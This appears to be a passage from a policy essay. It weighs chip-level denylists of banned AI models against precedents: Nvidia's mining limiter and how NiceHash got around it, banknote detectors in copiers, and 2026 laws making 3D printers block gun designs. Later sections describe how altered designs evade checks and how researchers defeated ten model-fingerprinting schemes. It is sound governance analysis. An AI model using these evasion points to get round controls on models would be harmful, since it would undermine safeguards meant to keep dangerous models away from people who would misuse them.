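|---|---|---|---|
| Earnings per day | $11.75 | $8.23 | $5.88 |
| Days to earn back $699 | 59 | 85 | 119 |
| Worth to a miner | $1,661 | $1,163 | $831 |

Even at half speed, the card was worth more to a miner than its $699 launch price. The limiter could have lowered resale prices substantially, but gamers would still have had to compete with miners for cards at that price. In August, NiceHash recovered part of the lost speed, which restored about $330 of the value the limiter had removed.

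Running a banned AI model at half speed would reduce its usefulness even less. It would give the same answers more slowly, and somebody planning a cyberattack could probably wait. A chip with a denylist would have to block the model completely.

### Effects on other programs

The limiter seems to have caused very few false alarms. Smith never saw it slow anything but mining on the RTX 3060, and the test of the revised card found no difference in games. In October 2021, Puget Systems, a workstation builder, compared two RTX 3070s from the same manufacturer, one with the limiter and one without. It ran six programs for video editing, rendering and building 3D models from photographs. The limited card was as fast as the other in all six, and even very slightly faster, perhaps because individual cards vary.

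Some users reported slowdowns. CGDirector's *Do Nvidia’s LHR “Lite Hash Rate” GPUs Perform Worse?* calls these reports greatly exaggerated and says any real differences more likely came from cheaper cooling or lower factory clock speeds than from the limiter. A test of one pair of cards in six programs cannot rule out problems in less common software, but so many users would probably have noticed a serious fault.

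The limiter also slowed the mining of some similar currencies, such as Ethereum Classic, which split from Ethereum in 2016 and used an almost identical algorithm. It didn't slow the mining of others, and miners could switch to one of those or mine one alongside Ethereum.

Gamers who mined on their cards in their spare time also lost half their hash rate, even though they had bought the cards for gaming, as Nvidia intended. TweakTown argued that people who have paid for a graphics card should be able to use it however they like.

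### Whether gamers got cheaper cards

Nvidia had promised that the limiter would get more cards to gamers at better prices. Prices did fall, but the timing suggests the limiter was not the main reason. The Block's *Crypto mining platform NiceHash says it developed workaround to Nvidia hash rate* (2022) reported that they had been dropping since at least the start of 2022. By May, just as miners were regaining full speed, some cards cost no more than their list price, according to Slashdot's *Nvidia's LHR Limiter Has Fallen, But Gamers Shouldn't Worry*. TechPowerUp attributes the fall in prices to the cryptocurrency crash and, later, the end of Ethereum mining.

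In Wilson's data for June to September 2021, a 1 per cent rise in Ethereum's price went with a 0.22 per cent rise in the resale price of an RTX 3080. These cards didn't have the limiter, so the data don't show whether it helped. A better test would compare resale prices for the same card with and without the limiter.

GPU mining has since returned with a different currency, Pearl. *The Usefulness Gap in Proof-of-Useful-Work* (2026) estimates that Pearl mining raised rents for cheaper GPUs on one marketplace by 23 per cent. Those rents rose 38 per cent, while rents for data-centre GPUs, which Pearl's miners use less, rose 15 per cent. The estimate assumes that both would otherwise have risen equally. Pearl has its own mining protocol, so a limiter designed for Ethereum would presumably not have detected it.

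### Limits on AI in cards for China

Nvidia later slowed AI work on a gaming card because of American export rules. The RTX 5090D, announced for China in January 2025, matched the ordinary RTX 5090 in memory and number of cores but was 29 per cent slower at AI calculations, according to TechNode (2025).

It is less clear how the card did this. Before it went on sale, a user on a Chinese forum claimed that it locked itself about three seconds after detecting certain AI work or mining, but that generative AI was apparently unaffected (Tom's Hardware's *China-tailored RTX 5090D has AI and cryptomining limiters*). If so, the limiter did not restrict the kind of AI that a model list would mostly cover.

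HWCooling's *GeForce RTX 5090 gets Chinese D version, no performance reduction* warned that a signed driver without the restriction might leak from Nvidia again, and that this time a government might send spies to get it. Nvidia restricted the card's successor through firmware and also cut its memory from 32 to 24 gigabytes, which no leaked driver can restore. However, Peddie's *Second best not good enough, says China* (2026) reports that Chinese customs stopped approving imports of the new card in May 2026 without giving a reason. A government could likewise refuse chips that carry a foreign list of allowed or banned models.

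### Why models are harder to recognise

When Nvidia announced the limiter, readers of Smith and Cutress's article argued about whether it could work. Billy Tallis compared it to putting an antivirus program in the driver, because a chip cannot easily identify a program's purpose. Another reader replied that a cryptocurrency is much less adaptable than a virus. Changing Ethereum's algorithm would have split the currency in two, so all miners had to keep doing the same calculation.

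Nvidia's limiter failed even though Ethereum's mining algorithm was stable, because changing it required agreement among users. AI models are less stable, since anyone can fine-tune or compress one without other users' agreement.

A model's behaviour on the chip is also a poor guide to which model it is. A chip could probably distinguish a language model from a game by how each uses memory. But Kimi K3 and the law firm's fine-tune of it perform the same operations in the same order, with slightly different numbers. A behavioural rule that caught one would also catch the other, much as the limiter caught Ethereum Classic, so a denylist has to compare weights to tell them apart.

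Miners had an unusually strong reason to defeat the limiter, because each percentage point of speed earned them more money on every card. Fewer people would profit from running a banned model, so there might be less effort to defeat a denylist. But a denylist would fail at its main purpose if even a handful of dangerous people got around it, whereas Nvidia could tolerate some mining as long as most miners went elsewhere. A delay of fifteen months might still be useful. Moonshot replaced K3 after about three months, and a delay would give defenders time to fix weaknesses that the model could exploit.

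### The chip maker's incentives

Nvidia could design the limiter to suit its own business because no law required the limiter and no regulator tested it. Nvidia also faced no fine for releasing the wrong driver. It could exempt the RTX 3090 because miners found that card less attractive, and it could drop the limiter once the company no longer needed it.

Nvidia would have less to gain from a model list than from the limiter, which steered miners towards another Nvidia product. Customers who wanted a banned model might buy another company's chips. Nvidia has also publicly opposed restrictions on open-weight models. A law could give it a stronger reason to cooperate by penalizing faulty releases and requiring outside tests of each driver before publication. Such tests might well have caught the March 2021 mistake, since journalists discovered it just by running a mining program. They would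 have helped less against NiceHash, whose engineers had as long as they needed to study cards already on sale.

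## Printers that refuse banknotes and gun parts

Nvidia's limiter kept most cards from mining at full speed for about 15 months. Central banks have had longer-lasting success with a banknote denylist, which many colour copiers, scanners and image editors have enforced for over twenty years. In 2026 New York and California passed laws meant to make 3D printers block gun parts in a similar way. Gun parts are much harder to recognise, because their designers don't want to help printers identify them.

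### How a copier recognises a banknote

Central banks started work on the problem in the early 1990s, when colour copiers and scanners were becoming good enough to copy money. In May 2000 the central bank governors of the G10, a group of large industrial economies, approved a system aimed at home computers, according to the Central Bank Counterfeit Deterrence Group (CBCDG), which developed it. Several leading hardware and software makers adopted the system voluntarily. The CBCDG now has 36 members, all central banks or note-printing authorities.

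Two of the marks that machines detect are publicly known. In 2002 Markus Kuhn, a computer scientist at Cambridge, noticed that a colour copier would not copy anything with a certain arrangement of five small circles. He called it the EURion constellation, because he found it on euro notes and it looked like Orion. Many countries disguise the circles as part of the picture. On the American $20 note, they are the zeros in a scatter of small yellow 20s.

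The other mark is a digital watermark from the American company Digimarc, hidden in the note's artwork. Currency News describes the watermark as the central part of the system, which came into use in 2004, and reports that Digimarc's contract runs to the end of 2029. When a machine detects a protected note, it stops copying and alerts the user.

The central banks keep the rest secret. Fraud Intelligence's *Making money* reports that while they were developing the system, a spokeswoman for the Bank for International Settlements, which serves central banks, said little more than that it would "interfere with the unauthorised reproduction of banknotes". Even the companies that install the detector may not know how it works. In January 2004 Adobe admitted that its image editor Photoshop contained one. The central banks had supplied it as finished code without explaining it.

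There is little public evidence of how much counterfeiting this prevents. The CBCDG says its technologies deter digital counterfeiting and reduce people's losses, but it is not a neutral judge. There is also no obvious comparison group, because the system reached so many machines at about the same time. In 2014 the US Secret Service said that almost 60 per cent of the counterfeit money recovered in the country the year before had come from inkjet or laser printers, up from less than 1 per cent twenty years earlier. The detectors clearly hadn't stopped people from printing money at home, but home printers had also become far more common, and American notes issued before the marks were added are still legal tender. The system may well discourage someone who tries to copy a note at the office on a whim, though nobody seems to have measured this.

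### Why the banknote list has lasted

Banknote detection works mainly because the issuer wants machines to recognise its notes. A central bank can put the same mark on every note it prints, so the detector needs no register of designs. A scanner sold in 2005 could refuse a note issued in 2025 without an update, as long as the new note has the old mark. By contrast, a chip with a denylist of models needs a new entry for every banned model.

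The set of protected objects is also small, and only a few dozen institutions can add to it. Those institutions could choose a mark that almost never appears in other pictures, so false alarms are rare. A counterfeiter can't change the picture much, because a fake is worthless unless it looks like the real note.

Finally, hardly anyone has a good reason to copy a banknote. Those who do, such as advertisers and film-makers, can ask the central bank what its rules allow. Most owners never learn that their scanner has a detector, so they have no reason to look for a scanner without one.

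Anyone who wants an image editor without a banknote detector can find one, such as GIMP, which is free. GIMP's source code is public, so including a detector would show counterfeiters how it worked, and any programmer could remove it. Central banks can tolerate such gaps because a few more fakes do limited harm. They also have other defences, including security features that a home printer cannot reproduce.

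### What a 3D printer sees

A 3D printer builds an object by laying down thin layers of material, usually plastic. The user draws a design on a computer or downloads one, and a program called a slicer cuts it into layers and converts them into G-code, a long list of movements for the printer to make. One simple rectangular part needs 173,490 lines of G-code, according to the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group. Each line is a command, such as to move from one point to another while pushing out plastic. EFF points out that the printer follows these commands without any overall representation of what it is making.

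A chip running an AI model is in a similar position, because it receives blocks of numbers without the model's name. A printer's processor is also far weaker than a GPU. EFF thinks many printers could not rebuild the shape from the G-code and compare it with a library of gun parts. It expects manufacturers to put the check in the slicer instead, and to have the printer accept only G-code signed by that slicer. The printer would then have an allowlist of slicers, and the slicer would have a denylist of designs.

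### What the three bills require

Under California's bill AB 2047, New York's budget law and Washington's House Bill 2321, nobody could sell a 3D printer in the state unless it checked every design and refused those for guns or certain gun parts. The three measures differ a good deal in how they would achieve this.

The strictest bill, Washington State Legislature's *House Bill 2321* (2026), would have banned sales of printers without the check after July 1, 2027. The attorney general would have kept a database of gun designs, collected partly by searching public internet forums and updated at least once a year. The check would have had to catch modified versions of those designs and withstand attempts by a user "with significant technical skill" to defeat it. Manufacturers would have had to swear under penalty of perjury that their printers complied. The bill died when the legislature's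 session ended on March 12, 2026, according to BillTrack50 (2026). Legislators passed a different bill, HB 2320, which bans making guns on such machines without the proper permits but does not require the machines to block anything, according to The Front (2026).

New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed that state's version on May 27, 2026, according to NRA-ILA's *New York* (2026), an article from the lobbying arm of the National Rifle Association. Under New York State Senate's *Firearm prevention technology requirements for three-dimensional printers* (2026), a working group has a year to recommend standards, and a state agency then has nine months to turn them into rules. If the group decides that blocking is not technically feasible, there will be no rules unless it later decides otherwise. The agency may keep a library of gun designs, including scans of guns that police have seized.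 The ban on sales starts a year after the rules, according to New York State Senate's *Three-dimensional printers* (2026). If each step takes as long as the law allows, the ban will start around May 2029.

California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed AB 2047 on September 26, 2026, after legislators had weakened it considerably. The June 2026 version set civil penalties of up to $25,000 per violation, required a public list of compliant printers and made it a crime to disable the check in order to make guns, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 2047* (2026). None of these provisions is in the final text, which CalMatters' *AB 2047* (2026) reproduces. The law now depends on ASTM International, a private organisation that writes technical standards. If ASTM publishes a standard showing that blocking is feasible, the state's Department of Justice has two years to write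 its own rules, and the ban on sales starts a year later. If ASTM has not published a standard by July 1, 2029, the department can stop checking for one.

Legislative staff heard in June that ASTM would publish its standard a few months before September 2028. If the department accepted the standard in July 2028, the ban would start by July 2031.

| | California | New York | Washington |
|---|---|---|---|
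| Machines covered | 3D printers | 3D printers and computer-controlled cutting machines | 3D printers and computer-controlled cutting machines |
| What they must block | Guns and devices that turn a gun into a machine gun | The same, plus unfinished frames and other major gun components | The same as California, plus unfinished frames |
| Who keeps the list of designs | The law does not say | A state agency may keep a library | The attorney general |
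| Certification of printers | The state may require manufacturers to certify their own | None in the law, though the rules could add it | Manufacturers attest under penalty of perjury |
| Penalties | None named | $5,000 per product for gun-industry sellers; court orders and lawsuits for any seller | For companies, a felony with a fine of up to $15,000; for individuals, a felony from the second offence |
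| Position in December 2026 | Law, but the sales ban awaits an ASTM standard | Law, but the sales ban awaits the working group and the rules | Dead |

None of the three would require the government to test each printer before sale. An early draft of California's bill required the state to certify the detection software, but legislators dropped that requirement too.

The requirement applies to sales, so people can keep using the printers they have. *California’s new 3D printer law targets gun-making technology* (Udinmwen, 2026) describes existing machines as exempt. The June version also let owners resell older printers privately, but the final version has no such exception, so these sales could become illegal unless the department adds one.

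### The evidence on printed guns

Supporters mostly cite the growth in printed guns that police find. Everytown for Gun Safety, the campaign group that sponsored California's bill, reports that recoveries rose by 1,000 per cent, or elevenfold, between 2020 and 2024. The increase started from a low number, so it is a poor measure of how common printed guns are. *It's not going to work* (Lieb, 2026) reports that federal authorities received about 1,600 privately made guns recovered in crimes in 2017 and nearly 27,500 in 2023. Those figures count printed guns together with guns assembled from kits.

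California's count of ghost guns, which are hard to trace because they have no serial numbers, has fallen recently. It had risen from three in 2013 to nearly 11,000 in 2021, when ghost guns made up 18.5 per cent of all guns that police linked to crime, according to the California Senate Committee on Public Safety's *AB 2047* (2026). By 2025 the count was 37 per cent below its 2021 level, according to *Newsom Signs 10-Bill Gun Safety Package, Citing State's No. 1 Ranking* (2026). Printed guns could still be increasing within that smaller total, especially since California has made ghost gun kits harder to buy.

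Everytown also lists individual cases. In February 2026, investigators found 27 finished or nearly finished printed guns and two printers in a San Jose teenager's bedroom. Police in Santa Rosa seized three printers and 167 guns, but that case is weaker evidence because 150 of the guns had their serial numbers removed, which suggests that most came from a factory.

### False matches and altered designs

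Many gun parts have ordinary shapes. Rory Mir of EFF told Lieb that a check might block harmless pipes, or an S-shaped wall hook that looks like a part for converting a rifle into a machine gun. Film props and toy guns are even harder to distinguish because they are meant to look like guns. California exempts printers used only to make props for the entertainment industry, but not those parents use to make toys. Even if a check is accurate, most of the designs it blocks could be harmless, as with a similarity test for models.

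Physna, which sells shape-matching software, says the technology is mature and ready for this use, but the Public Safety Committee's staff looked for existing performance standards for gun-detection software and found none. The June version of California's bill would have required limits on false alarms and missed guns. The final law leaves such details to the department.

Altered designs may be the bigger problem. A coalition of technology and civil-rights groups told the committee that changing a design enough to get past any such check takes very little skill. EFF adds that only the first person needs that skill, since others can download the altered design. Similarly, once NiceHash had released its program, others could download it to get around Nvidia's limiter. A database updated once a year, as Washington proposed, could leave a new design unlisted for months. Bill Decker, who heads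 the Association of 3D Printing, supports the laws but told Lieb that "it's not going to work", and called them mainly a political statement.

The best reply comes from Farrar, in *“Blueprint Blocking” is New York’s New Battleground Against Ghost Guns*: supporters are counting on inconvenience. Most people who might print a gun are not experts, and some will give up if the first file they download doesn't work. This seems plausible for a curious teenager, but less so for someone who makes guns to sell and stands to make money by getting past the check.

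Inconvenience would also put off some casual users of banned AI models, but a model that helps even one determined person make a biological weapon could do far more harm than a printed gun.

### Open-source firmware

Unlike scanners, many 3D printers run firmware that their owners can read, change and replace. A popular example is Marlin, which volunteers develop and many manufacturers install on the printers they sell. If Marlin included a gun check, any competent programmer could remove it and share the modified version. A manufacturer could stop this by making the printer accept only firmware it has signed, as Nvidia does with its GPUs. But Marlin's licence requires a company that sells consumer devices with the firmware to let buyers install their own versions. To lock the printer, the manufacturer would have to break the licence or write new firmware.

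Even a manufacturer that did so could not cover everyone, because hobbyists build printers from widely sold motors, rails and circuit boards. A rule on printer sales doesn't easily reach someone who buys the components separately.

Makers therefore see the laws as a threat to open-source printing in general. Techdirt's *New York’s New 3D Printing Law, As Written, Is Extremely Harmful* reports proposals by the maker Phillip Torrone to exempt open-source firmware, drop compulsory scanning and focus on people who intend to make guns. It quotes the argument that "We don't require lathes to phone home before turning metal." EFF also fears that manufacturers will use the rule to tie customers to their own slicers and materials, and that a printer could become useless if its manufacturer went out of business.

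Legislators partly addressed these objections. Under the June version of California's bill, the state would have to consider designs that worked with open-source software, provided they were as hard to defeat as the others. The committee's staff also thought the proposed crime of disabling the check was unlikely to apply to hobbyists, because it required an intent to make guns. Exempting all open-source firmware would be simpler, but anyone who wanted to print guns could then use an exempt printer.

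Open source is less of an obstacle to a model list in a chip than to a gun check in a 3D printer, because GPU firmware is already closed and signed, and nobody builds a modern GPU at home. But the frameworks that load models are mostly open, so a check placed in one of them would be as easy to remove as a gun check in Marlin.

### Scanning every design

To find gun parts, the software has to examine everything people print. The coalition argues that printers lack the computing power to do this, so owners would have to upload their designs to the manufacturer. Designs for a company's unreleased product or a patient's medical device would then pass through somebody else's computers. Several aerospace companies also opposed the California bill.

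Neither New York's nor California's law requires uploading, and a slicer on the owner's computer could do the comparison there. But the computer would then need some form of the library of gun designs, which a state doesn't want on every home computer. New York allows only manufacturers, software vendors and experts to access the library, and requires the agency to prevent leaks. A slicer could perhaps store just enough measurements of each part to recognise it but not to print it. Denylists of AI models have an advantage here, because nobody can reconstruct a model from its hash.

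Critics also worry about what governments or companies might add to the list later. EFF's examples are spare parts that infringe a trademark and models that somebody considers obscene. Farrar mentions the 3D-printed whistles that protesters have used against immigration raids. Supporters can point out that the laws cover only guns and gun parts, and a legislature would have to amend them to cover anything else. The need for an amendment protects against the state more than against manufacturers, which could add their own bans to a check that customers cannot remove.

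Courts may help critics less than they hope. In 2026 a federal appeals court ruled on New Jersey's ban on distributing files for printed guns. According to the Judiciary Committee's analysis, the court held that computer code is not automatically protected speech, and that anyone challenging such a law must show that the code expresses something. That test would also weaken the argument that model weights are protected speech.

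### Marking a model before release

Weights published so far generally have no mark that a chip could detect, and nobody can add one to the copies of Kimi K3 that people have already downloaded. A chip with a list of published models would therefore have to recognise them by comparing them with known examples, as a printer recognises gun parts.

Developers could mark future models, but a determined opponent can defeat the marks that researchers have tried. SILK, the design that rechecks weights as a chip reads them, uses marks that are meant to fail when anybody alters the weights, while a denylist would need marks that last. In *Scalable Fingerprinting of Large Language Models*, Nasery, Hayase and colleagues (2025) trained a model with eight billion weights to give set answers to 24,576 secret questions. The model did not become noticeably worse at other tasks, and the marks remained after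 ordinary fine-tuning. But in a second paper that year, *Are Robust LLM Fingerprints Adversarially Robust?*, Nasery and other colleagues completely defeated ten schemes for marking models while keeping the models useful. A chip would also have to run a model and question it to find such marks, so it could not check for them while loading the weights.

A better mark would still need the developer's cooperation. A central bank marks its notes so that machines won't copy them. Moonshot published K3 so that people would copy it, and has little reason to help a foreign government block it. A government could require marks on models released in its own country, but developers elsewhere could ignore the rule. A chip with a denylist would run their unmarked models, just as a copier will copy any picture without the mark.
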